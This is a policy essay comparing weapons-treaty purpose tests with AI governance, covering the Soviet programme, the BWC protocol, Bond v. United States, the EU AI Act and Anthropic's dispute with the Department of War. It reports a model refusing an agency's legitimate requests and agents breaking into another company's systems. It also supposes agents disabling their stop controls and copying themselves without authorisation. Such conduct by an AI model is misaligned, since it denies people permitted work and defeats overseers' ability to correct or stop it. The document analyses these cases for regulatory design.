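Inspectors in Syria at least had a declaration to question. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no binding system of declarations to support its purpose test. Perry Robinson (1998), in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*, wrote that the convention makes "essentially no provision" for procedures or an organisation to carry out its rules. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-containment laboratories, but nobody checks the reports and many governments never send one. Almost every country has still joined, and Lele (2025), in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, counts 189 members.

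### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and ratified it in 1975. By then its leaders had decided to expand their germ weapons work. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Perry Robinson (1998) notes in *The CWC Verification Regime* that the Soviet Union built large production capacity for weapons inside its civilian drug and biotechnology industry. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and covered anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

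A vaccine business was a good disguise for a weapons program under this treaty, because both need dangerous germs, fermenters to grow them in and sealed rooms to protect the staff. An outsider might have told the two apart by comparing fermenter capacity with the number of vaccine doses, but no outsider had the right to enter.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and repeated this explanation when the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980. The United States could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

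Western scientists disagreed about the meat story. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later co-wrote the draft treaty on individual crimes, at first thought it plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city to find out where the victims had been on the likely day of the escape. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. The team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. Any vaccine laboratory could justify holding that much, so the deaths were evidence of an anthrax escape but did not by themselves prove a weapons programme.

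Proof of the Soviet program came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leaders in private, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that seemed to go well beyond vaccine work, but their hosts described all of it as defensive.

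Soviet specialists made a return visit to American sites that December. Among them was Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head. He wrote in his memoir that he had believed the Americans were hiding a weapons programme of their own. The plants he saw were abandoned. He emigrated to the United States in 1992 and gave the most detailed account of the Soviet work, though other specialists dispute parts of it.

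In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, acknowledged that the military had caused it and ordered the weapons work to stop. Russia agreed to further visits, but they lapsed in the mid-1990s before any Western team had entered the military laboratories.

The treaty's definition of a weapon clearly covered the Soviet program, since nobody could claim that anthrax made for warheads was lawful. But finding out about the program took 17 years from the treaty's entry into force, and it depended on a defector and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

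### The American defensive projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on three secret United States projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built copies of a small Soviet bomb for spreading germs and tested them with harmless substitutes. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts on open sale, to learn whether terrorists could do the same, and had used it to grow harmless bacteria. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in 1997, to test whether the American vaccine would work against it.

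The government called all three projects defensive. Article I allows protective purposes, and the quantities were small. Critics' strongest objection was to the bomb, because the clause on weapons and equipment has no exception for protection. The government's defenders could reply that the clause covers only devices designed for "hostile purposes", and that engineers had built the bomb to measure a threat. Government lawyers had disagreed about whether the bomb was legal.

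The anthrax plan shows most clearly why the same experiment can be read as either defensive or offensive. A scientist inserts the genes, grows a little of the new strain, vaccinates some animals and exposes them to it. If the animals die, the experiment has shown both that soldiers need a better vaccine and how an attacker could defeat the existing one. The strain, the amount grown and the laboratory notes would be the same for either purpose.

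The two programmes diverge later and mostly outside the laboratory. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) quotes the American government's definition of a biological warfare programme, a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire germs for use as a weapon. The likely signs of such an effort include military training, doctrine and plans. No public evidence showed the United States preparing to use germs, and this is the best reason for accepting its explanation. But an inspector in the laboratory could not have seen those signs, and a foreign government had to take their absence on trust.

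A broad reading of "protective" has no obvious limit. If defenders may build whatever an enemy might build, they may do almost everything short of mass production. But a narrow reading leaves engineers who have never tested a germ bomb to guess how far its contents will spread and whether their detectors will pick them up.

The United States could have reduced the suspicion by mentioning the projects in its yearly reports. A full account would have revealed the gaps in its defences, but a short notice that the work existed, with its purpose and the body supervising it, would have given away much less. Alibek's story suggests that silence can do harm, because he and his colleagues had justified their own work partly by what they imagined the Americans were doing.

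### The protocol and its lists

Six weeks before the newspaper story, the United States had rejected an agreement that would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes. Members had begun working towards it after the Soviet disclosures and the 1991 Gulf War. Government experts studied possible ways to check compliance in 1992 and 1993, and a special conference in September 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to draft measures for a binding agreement. The group negotiated in Geneva from 1995 to 2001.

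Its draft protocol borrowed the main parts of the chemical treaty's system, with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. It differed in what it listed. The chemical schedules name substances, whereas most of the protocol's triggers for a declaration described places and activities:

- biodefence programmes and their facilities
- laboratories with the highest level of containment
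- other high-containment laboratories doing certain kinds of production or genetic modification
- plant-disease laboratories above a certain floor area
- factories above a certain capacity, or making vaccines for people or animals
- certain work with listed germs and toxins, namely production above a set capacity, genetic modification and deliberately turning them into an aerosol

Dando and Whitby reproduce these categories from a 2001 evaluation of the chairman's text. Only the last category expressly depended on a list of agents. In a 1998 draft, the negotiators also tried to cover factories that did not work with listed agents. Perry Robinson quotes the clause, which would have applied above a total fermenter capacity of either 100 or 1,000 litres, with both figures still in square brackets.

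Listing agents was controversial because an attacker can make a weapon from almost any germ, so a list might mislead its users. In 1984 members of a religious sect in Oregon put salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, into restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Salmonella would be awkward to list as a warfare agent because hospital laboratories handle it every day. Genetic engineering makes the problem worse, since a scientist can move a dangerous trait from a listed germ into an unlisted one. Russia wanted the protocol to include definitions and threshold quantities, but other delegations feared that a threshold would seem to permit anything below it.

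This is a sound argument against using a list to define the ban, but the protocol's list, like the chemical schedules, would only have set out what states had to declare. "Any germ" is also an exaggeration for weapons meant to kill thousands. Few germs can survive drying, spread through the air and reliably cause serious illness, and Soviet scientists put much of their effort into well-known ones. A short list could therefore have drawn attention to much of the most dangerous work, as long as nobody assumed it was complete.

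### Why the United States refused

Ambassador Donald Mahley announced the American decision on 25 July 2001. He told the group that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". In his view, the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. The talks needed consensus, so the decision ended them.

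Graham Pearson and his colleagues at Bradford University, who had spent years writing papers for the delegates, published a 48-page reply the next month, which Dando and Whitby, members of the same project, summarise. Pearson's group pointed out that Mahley himself had called for mandatory declarations and visits to facilities in 1994, and that in July 1998 the United States had joined 28 other states in urging rapid agreement on much the same measures. They also argued that he was applying the wrong standard, because no inspection system can give complete information and the protocol's purpose was to build confidence over time. John Gee, the OPCW's deputy head, had reported that declarations under the chemical treaty "answered a lot of questions" for which governments had previously relied on press reports and intelligence estimates.

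The Bradford group was defending a project it had worked on for years, but it was right about the standard. As Mahley argued, visitors to a vaccine plant could not certify that a country had no weapons programme, but they could have noticed that the plant made far fewer vaccines than its size implied, and the government would then have had to explain why. The worry about business secrets deserved some weight, though Perry Robinson had observed in 1998 that the drug industry was already subject to the chemical treaty, including its short-notice inspections.

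Mahley gave a franker account in 2010, writing that a protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders. He said officials had studied other countries' proposals closely enough to criticise them, but nobody had worked on alternatives. He also called the chemical treaty an "albatross" for the negotiators, because so many Western delegations had treated it as their model. His account weakens the claim that biological verification is impossible, since, as he tells it, the United States had not seriously looked for another way to do it.

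### The working group and the AI proposal

Talks about verification stalled for two decades. In 2021 the United States proposed a working group on measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", according to CBW Events (2022), which reports on the treaty's meetings. The 2022 review conference created the group. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers "possible legally-binding measures".

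On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification ...". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant", but that some specialists now think true verification is impossible because biotechnology is dual-use. Fluegel urges governments to use the president's interest anyway, for example by having AI tools help poorer countries compile their yearly reports.

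Few details followed. American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, and their flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes the event. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that AI could help governments with their reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification in the last paragraph of his remarks but did not connect it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the subject.

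DiNanno's suggestions are useful, but they would not establish a laboratory's purpose. Software that searches scientific papers might find a laboratory altering anthrax to resist a vaccine, but the paper would not show whether the work was meant to protect soldiers or to attack them. A secret programme would publish nothing. AI would help more if inspectors could give it purchase and production records from the sites, but the treaty gives nobody a right to those records.

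Biological weapons are also becoming harder to inspect for. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), from the American National Defense University, argues that a biological weapon may now be a sequence of design tools, DNA orders and experiments spread across several countries, rather than a single object. Article I still covers the result, but an inspector would find only one harmless-looking step at each site.

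Meanwhile the working group missed its deadline of December 2025 and went on into 2026. By the end of its August session, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The remainder included some of the most disputed points. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Exporting and importing countries still disagreed about controls on trade in biological materials and equipment, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation.)

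The August compromise took its verification headings from Article I, not from a list of germs. According to a United Nations transcript, the facilitator explained that a future group would discuss prohibited activities, then agents and toxins "including quantities", and finally equipment and means of delivery. Delegates accepted nearly all of this.

The last session opened on 7 December 2026 and had five days to finish. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus so that the 2027 review conference could adopt the report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Agreement would bring a mechanism to review scientific advances, another to promote cooperation, and further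 talks on verification, but not inspectors.

### A missing list or missing inspections

The chemical treaty added both lists and inspections, so comparing it with the biological treaty cannot show which addition mattered more. Individual cases give a better idea.

A list of germs would have made little difference to the Soviet programme, because anthrax, plague and smallpox would have been among the first entries and everybody already knew that making them into weapons was illegal. A list of facilities might have done more. The Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each. Their combined capacity was 200 times the higher of the two thresholds in the 1998 draft. If the Soviet Union had left the plant out of its declaration, Western governments could have accused it of an omission without proving what the fermenters were for. If it had declared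 the plant as a civilian factory, only a visit could have tested the claim.

Iraq shows what access can achieve. After the 1991 Gulf War the Security Council sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's weapons, and Iraq denied having made any germ weapons. The inspectors learned that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but the inspectors estimated that its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced agents for germ weapons, and it disclosed more the next month after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

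The inspectors had applied a types-and-quantities test to a substance that no list of germs would include. They had powers that only a defeated country would accept, and still needed four years. Perry Robinson wrote in 1998 that the conduct of Iraq and the Soviet Union had no doubt made people wary of an international system that depends heavily on national agencies. He proposed strengthening the links between national and international authorities without reducing the role of the national ones.

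The American projects posed a different problem, because a list would not have settled whether copying a Soviet bomb was protective. Inspectors would have found harmless fillings, as the government described. Compulsory declarations might have helped most, by disclosing the projects before a newspaper did.

The treaty therefore failed more because it lacked inspections than because it lacked a list of germs. Inspectors do need a way to decide where to go, but in biology a list of facilities and activities would serve them better than a list of germs, because criteria such as fermenter size would still apply when a new strain appeared.

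But the treaty might not have existed if its drafters had insisted on inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a ban without them in 1972, whereas the chemical treaty, which grew out of the same talks, took another 21 years. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, says that even without inspections the ban did much to keep biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. Governments were ashamed to break it openly, which is partly why the Soviet Union went to such trouble to hide its factories.

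## Whose purpose counts when an AI model can serve any purpose

The Soviet government owned the factories in its biological weapons programme, employed the scientists and would have fired the warheads, so investigators had only one purpose to uncover. A general-purpose AI model may serve millions of people at once, so a purpose test for AI has to specify whose purpose counts.

The definition of chemical weapons in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts chemicals "intended for purposes not prohibited" without specifying who must intend them. The answer comes from the verbs in Article I. A state may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, or "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. The purpose that counts is that of the person who performs the act. An officer who fills a bomb with chlorine from a waterworks is guilty, but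 an exporter who supplied it to the waterworks in good faith is not.

Both treaties bind states, but they require each state to extend the ban to everyone else. Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Sims quotes, a state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. It must make such acts crimes, including when its own citizens commit them abroad, and must "not permit" them in any place under its control. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires states to "prohibit and prevent". Sims reads both provisions as requiring action, so a government that passes a law but does nothing to enforce it falls short.

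### A poisoned doorknob in Pennsylvania

Once a treaty's purpose test applies to private persons, it can conflict with ordinary criminal law. The best-known case is *Bond v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in June 2014.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and ordered potassium dichromate, which photographers use in printing, from Amazon. On at least 24 occasions she spread the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and the friend touched them only once, burning her thumb slightly and rinsing it with water. The local police took no action, but postal inspectors set up cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing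 mail and with using a chemical weapon.

The second charge followed from the wording of the American law that carries out the treaty. Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses, so they counted as toxic chemicals, and the law exempts only peaceful purposes and a few others, which do not include revenge. Bond argued that "peaceful" should mean the opposite of "warlike", but an appeals court disagreed.

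All nine Supreme Court justices sided with Bond, though for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress had not clearly meant to take over local crimes that the states already prosecute. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) describes this as a holding that Congress never intended to reach a "run of the mill" assault. Roberts also relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", which he thought depends on both the chemical and the circumstances. On the prosecutors' reading, he wrote, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. Bond's arsenic compound might still be a weapon if somebody put it in a city's water supply.

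Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win, but only because he thought the law unconstitutional as applied to her. He found the definition perfectly clear and complained that the majority had made it "broad and unintelligible". Under the majority's reading, detergent under the sink seemed no longer to be a weapon, but he asked what would happen if somebody used it to poison a neighbourhood water fountain. He argued that people could no longer tell from the text whether they were committing a serious crime.

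The court interpreted the American statute, not the treaty, although Roberts doubted that the states that negotiated the treaty cared about anything like Bond's assault. Still, the case exposes a weakness in the treaty's definition, which sets no minimum level of harm. The Special Committee of 1932 chose this deliberately for warfare. It works for armies, but when applied to private persons it covers domestic quarrels. The location of an attack does not separate such quarrels from serious attacks either, since the men who tried to kill Sergei Skripal also put their poison on a door handle.

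An AI prohibition would face this problem immediately because so many people use the models. A ban on using AI "to harm people" would cover a jealous spouse who asks a chatbot which plants cause rashes. Drafters could avoid this by writing a threshold into the ban, such as an attempt to cause mass casualties. Otherwise judges will have to invent one later, and Scalia's objection to that is a good one.

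### Crimes by individuals

Meselson and Robinson observe that people, as well as states, make decisions about weapons, but that the two treaties deal with individual responsibility only to a limited extent. Neither treaty obliges a state to prosecute a foreigner who made weapons in another country and then crossed its border. The Harvard Sussex draft convention would require a state that found such a suspect on its territory to prosecute or extradite him, whatever his nationality, as states already do with aircraft hijackers.

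The draft's offences cover anyone who knowingly develops or transfers a weapon, anyone who helps, and anyone who orders the work. Companies can be guilty too, where national law allows. A scientist can't plead that he was following orders. The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group in January 2002 and Britain spoke in its favour that November, but states have not adopted it.

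Applied to AI, the draft's method would judge each person by what they knew. An engineer who knowingly adapts a model to design nerve agents for a client would be guilty, but the company that trained the original model for general use and had never heard of the client would not be. This seems fair, but the method also rewards people who avoid finding out what their clients want. Courts in several countries treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but this removes the incentive only in flagrant cases.

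### Developers, deployers and users

The developer's purpose is the natural one to consider first for an AI model. Few companies can train the most capable models. They choose the training data and safeguards, and they keep records that an investigator could read. If a company trained a model specifically to cause blackouts, that purpose would be enough to condemn the project before anyone used the model.

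Most developers of dangerous capabilities will have had honest purposes. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written while Hickey worked at the AI company OpenAI, describes how cheaply others can convert a general-purpose model to new uses. A model trained to help with medical diagnosis could sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. If only the developer's purpose counted, a model built for honest purposes would be lawful even if it helped thousands of thieves.

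Defenders of the developer test could answer that investigators can compare a model's training with its claimed purpose, as the types-and-quantities test does for chemicals. That would work only for narrow models. A program for booking train tickets has no need of data on viruses, but any kind and amount of data fits a model meant to do everything. Hickey finds the same difficulty with computing power, which can serve climate research or military planning, though he still considers it the most promising input for telling civilian from military work.

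Deployers leave better evidence of purpose than developers do, because they write the model's instructions, connect it to tools and choose the customers. Connecting a model to a drone's controls, for example, reveals much more about the model's purpose than its training data does. But this evidence disappears when the deployer offers a general assistant to the public. And when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can run it without a deployer.

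Because a general assistant can serve any purpose, one remedy is to make deployers check who their customers are. A question that is suspicious from a stranger may be routine from a public health agency. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A deployer can check the identity of a government agency, but checking every subscriber would be expensive and intrusive, so these checks make sense mainly for the most dangerous functions.

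The case for judging an AI model's use by the user's purpose is that only the user knows what an answer is for. This test also fits Article I's ban on use, and it spares toolmakers from blame for every crime committed with their tools. But a user can lie, or split a project into requests that each look innocent. More seriously, a user with a harmless purpose may get a harmful result. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to bring more visitors to her website, and the agent disables a competitor's site, though she intended no attack. Real agents have done similar things. In July 2026, some that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

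It is reasonable for the shopkeeper to answer for the risks of the tools she uses, as a driver does, if the maker warned her or if she saw the agent attacking and let it continue. Otherwise, she is less able to prevent the harm than the companies that built and sold the agent, so a rule that counted only her purpose would leave nobody responsible.

### States and the systems themselves

The weapons treaties ultimately hold the state responsible, and there is a good argument for doing the same with AI. Only states can sign a treaty, license companies and punish them. A state can also gather information about the whole chain that no single company has.

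A state's purpose is a poor test, though, when the state is the likely offender. Under that test, the Soviet Union would have judged its own vaccine factories. Under Russia's argument that each government may define "law enforcement" for itself, governments would also judge themselves. The treaties fix the permitted purposes internationally, so that no national law can make a nerve gas attack legal. For AI, this approach would require states to agree on the purposes, and they would still have to judge each other's intentions. Hickey worries that they will misjudge them, because a rival's civilian model can easily become a military one.

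A company may train a model in one country and run it on computers in another for a user in a third. The chemical treaty covers a state's territory and its own citizens, so several states would often have authority over the same case, and each might leave it to the others. The Harvard Sussex draft's duty to prosecute or extradite would at least require a state to act once it had the suspect.

The remaining candidate is the AI system itself. When an agent reaches a result by a route that no person chose, its behaviour may be the only clue to what went wrong. If an agent repeatedly disables the controls that would stop it, an investigator may reasonably describe it as pursuing a goal, whether or not it has intentions in the human sense. An investigator who considered only human purposes would conclude that nothing forbidden had happened.

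But if the system's apparent goal were the purpose that counted, a company whose agent committed fraud could blame the agent, which no court can usefully fine or imprison. A company might even prefer to supervise its agent less, so that it could say the agent had acted alone. Investigators can keep responsibility with humans by treating the apparent goal as evidence of danger and asking which people knew of it and could have stopped the system.

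None of the five candidates works for every case, but the treaties suggest that drafters do not have to choose only one. They can judge training by the developer's purpose, an offer to the public by the deployer's purpose, and a request by the user's purpose. This method does not cover harm that results from the actions of several honest people, none of whom intended it.

### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

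The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from the provider's purpose but allows responsibility to shift to another party. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. An inspector can therefore establish the purpose from these materials, without having to find out what the provider privately intended.

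The purpose then determines many of the provider's duties. The provider of a program for summarising meetings has few, but a program for ranking job applicants counts as high-risk, so its provider must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

Under Article 25, responsibility can shift to whoever repurposes a system. An employer that sets a general chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, gives it a high-risk purpose and becomes its provider in law, with the duties that follow. The original provider must help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

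This solves part of the problem of the honest developer, because a company does not have to answer for every purpose a customer invents. It also gives companies a reason to define intended purposes narrowly and disclaim the rest. The Act limits that tactic by requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose, the Act adds separate duties that depend largely on what a model can do.

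Some of the Act's bans do not require a bad intention. Article 5 bans certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban therefore covers a company that planned the manipulation, but also one that only wanted people to spend more time with its product and never asked how the product achieved this. Regulators can prove an effect by studying users, without evidence of what the company intended, and they can act before the harm occurs if it is reasonably likely.

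The Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, a developer and a government had a dispute over these uses.

### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

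In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence work, or might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department formally applied the label in early March.

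The government argues that elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how a country fights. A shell manufacturer does not pick targets. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, objected to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Accountability is a serious point in the government's favour, since voters cannot remove a company's directors.

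Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions, but he gave different kinds of reasons for keeping the two restrictions. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A promise to stay within the law offers little protection against such surveillance. This is close to the difficulty of 1925, when Burton's clause depended on a prohibition that did not yet exist. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough. That objection does not depend on purpose, because a commander with entirely lawful aims could still kill the wrong people if the model made a mistake.

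Anthropic also had no way to check directly how the department used its model, or to technically enforce the restrictions, which existed only in the contract. In April, the D.C. Circuit had raised the question of whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). By August it was undisputed that the company could not do so for models in national security systems. Its position was similar to that of a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which relies on written promises and has no inspectors.

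The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May.

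At the same hearing Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model was "still unpredictable". He treated this as a reason to be wary of the supplier, while Anthropic treated the model's unreliability as a reason to keep it away from weapons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

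Neither ruling decides who should set the purposes of a military AI model. Lin's is mainly about retaliation and fair procedure, and the appeals court's is about the secretary's powers. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect only its right to refuse. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, so a limit in one developer's contract may send the customer to another. A treaty could bind all the developers and the governments too. The chemical convention states the permitted purposes itself, so members cannot use poison for "all lawful uses" under their own laws.

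### Harm that nobody intended

Amodei's argument about reliability leads to the hardest problem for a purpose test, which is that some of the gravest dangers from AI are accidents. The treaty does not cover an accidental chlorine leak, but this does little damage because safety laws deal with leaks. The AI accident that worries many researchers most is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes. Lin's order records as undisputed that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. If a system escaped its operators' control in this way, there might be no hostile purpose for the test to identify.

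Three remedies are available. Drafters can hold people responsible for harm they should have foreseen. They can impose a duty to prevent the harm. Or they can ban the behaviour outright, whatever anyone intended. The choice affects who would be in breach when, for example, an agent copies itself to an outside computer without permission:

| What happened | Foreseeability | Duty to prevent | Ban on the behaviour |
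|---|---|---|---|
| Tests had revealed the copying, and the company released the agent anyway | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| The company ran no tests | Breach if it should have known | Breach | Breach |
| The company tested and monitored carefully, and stopped the copying within minutes | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Researchers provoked the copying on purpose in a sealed laboratory | No breach | No breach | Breach, unless the ban has an exception |

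A foreseeability test would require the least change, since the AI Act already uses the concept and courts apply it to ordinary accidents. It can also cover behaviour that is rare in testing. If an agent copies itself in 4 of 1,000 test runs, and customers will run it a million times a day, the developer should expect about 4,000 such events daily and could not call the first one a surprise. But test conditions differ from real ones, and a rule limited to foreseeable harm is weakest against new behaviour, which is what people fear most from more capable systems. A developer might also run fewer tests in order to foresee less, unless the rule covers what it ought to have known.

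A duty to prevent does not depend on predicting the particular accident. The biological convention's words "prohibit and prevent" and the chemical convention's promise to "not permit" are both models. For AI, the duty could mean restricting an agent's access to other computers, monitoring what it does and keeping a working way to shut it down, all of which an inspector can check before anything goes wrong. Deciding how much prevention is enough is difficult. If any accident counted as a failure, careful companies would be punished along with careless ones, but a duty to take "reasonable" measures may come to require only what the industry already does. Governments may also neglect such a duty after accepting it, as they mostly did under the treaties for chemicals that were not on any list.

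An outright ban avoids arguments about both intention and care. The chemical convention does something similar with its one-tonne cap on Schedule 1 chemicals. A ban on self-copying would be just as blunt, but the behaviour would need careful definition. Ordinary software makes backups and starts extra copies of itself when demand rises, so the ban would have to depend on whether the operator had authorised the copying. It must also apply to people, because an AI agent cannot sign or obey a treaty. A state would therefore again take on a duty to prevent, by promising that nobody under its control will release a system that copies itself without authorisation or keep one running after the behaviour appears.

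A sensible ban would also need a purpose test to exempt protective research in sealed laboratories, because researchers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to learn how to stop it. A careless or dishonest company could claim the exemption. But the types-and-quantities test would work better here than it does for general-purpose models, because an inspector could check whether the network is sealed, how many copies of the model the experiment needs and whether the researchers delete them afterwards.

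## Lists and purpose tests in existing AI rules and proposals

Drafters of AI rules have already had to choose between lists and purpose tests. Most of the texts discussed here name forbidden practices, or limit what a model can do or how much computing power goes into it. Purpose usually plays a smaller part, as an exception or as one condition among several. Only the European Union's AI Act is law, and the rest are proposals.

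### The banned practices in Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act is a list. Since February 2025 it has been illegal in the EU to offer or use AI to:

- manipulate people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, where significant harm is likely
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty with similar results
- score people on their behaviour or character and then treat them unfairly because of the score
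- predict from profiling alone that somebody will commit a crime
- build face-recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of images
- infer emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons
- sort people by race, politics, religion or sexual orientation using biometric data
- identify people live in public places for the police, with some exceptions

The entries require different kinds of evidence. An inspector can check a company's image files for scraping without asking about motives. The entry on emotion recognition has an exception for certain purposes, and an employer could abuse it by calling ordinary surveillance of staff a safety measure, as governments have abused the "law enforcement" exemption.

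Article 5 of the EU AI Act has no general clause covering practices it does not list. It does not stop a shop from using AI to infer customers' emotions, because its ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. The Act also sets lighter rules for police who use facial recognition on recorded footage than for police who use it to scan crowds live.

The list soon proved incomplete. People used AI tools to make sexual images of real women and children, and the European Commission and Britain's online regulator, Ofcom, opened formal investigations, as noted in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban on AI that makes such images.

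The European Commission must consider once a year whether the list of banned practices in Article 5 of the EU AI Act needs changing, but only the Parliament and the member states can change it, by passing a new law. The Commission can itself amend the Act's annex of high-risk uses, which are legal but regulated. The chemical treaty's ban is also hard to amend, but it seldom needs amending because its purpose test already covers new poisons, whereas Article 5 covers a new practice only if it fits an existing entry.

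The police exception drew the most criticism. It allows live identification to find missing people, prevent imminent attacks and catch suspects in listed serious crimes. Human rights groups had wanted a complete ban. Lawmakers responded by requiring a judge or an independent authority to approve each use, in advance except in urgent cases.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act handles the most powerful general-purpose models differently. Under Article 51, a model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations.

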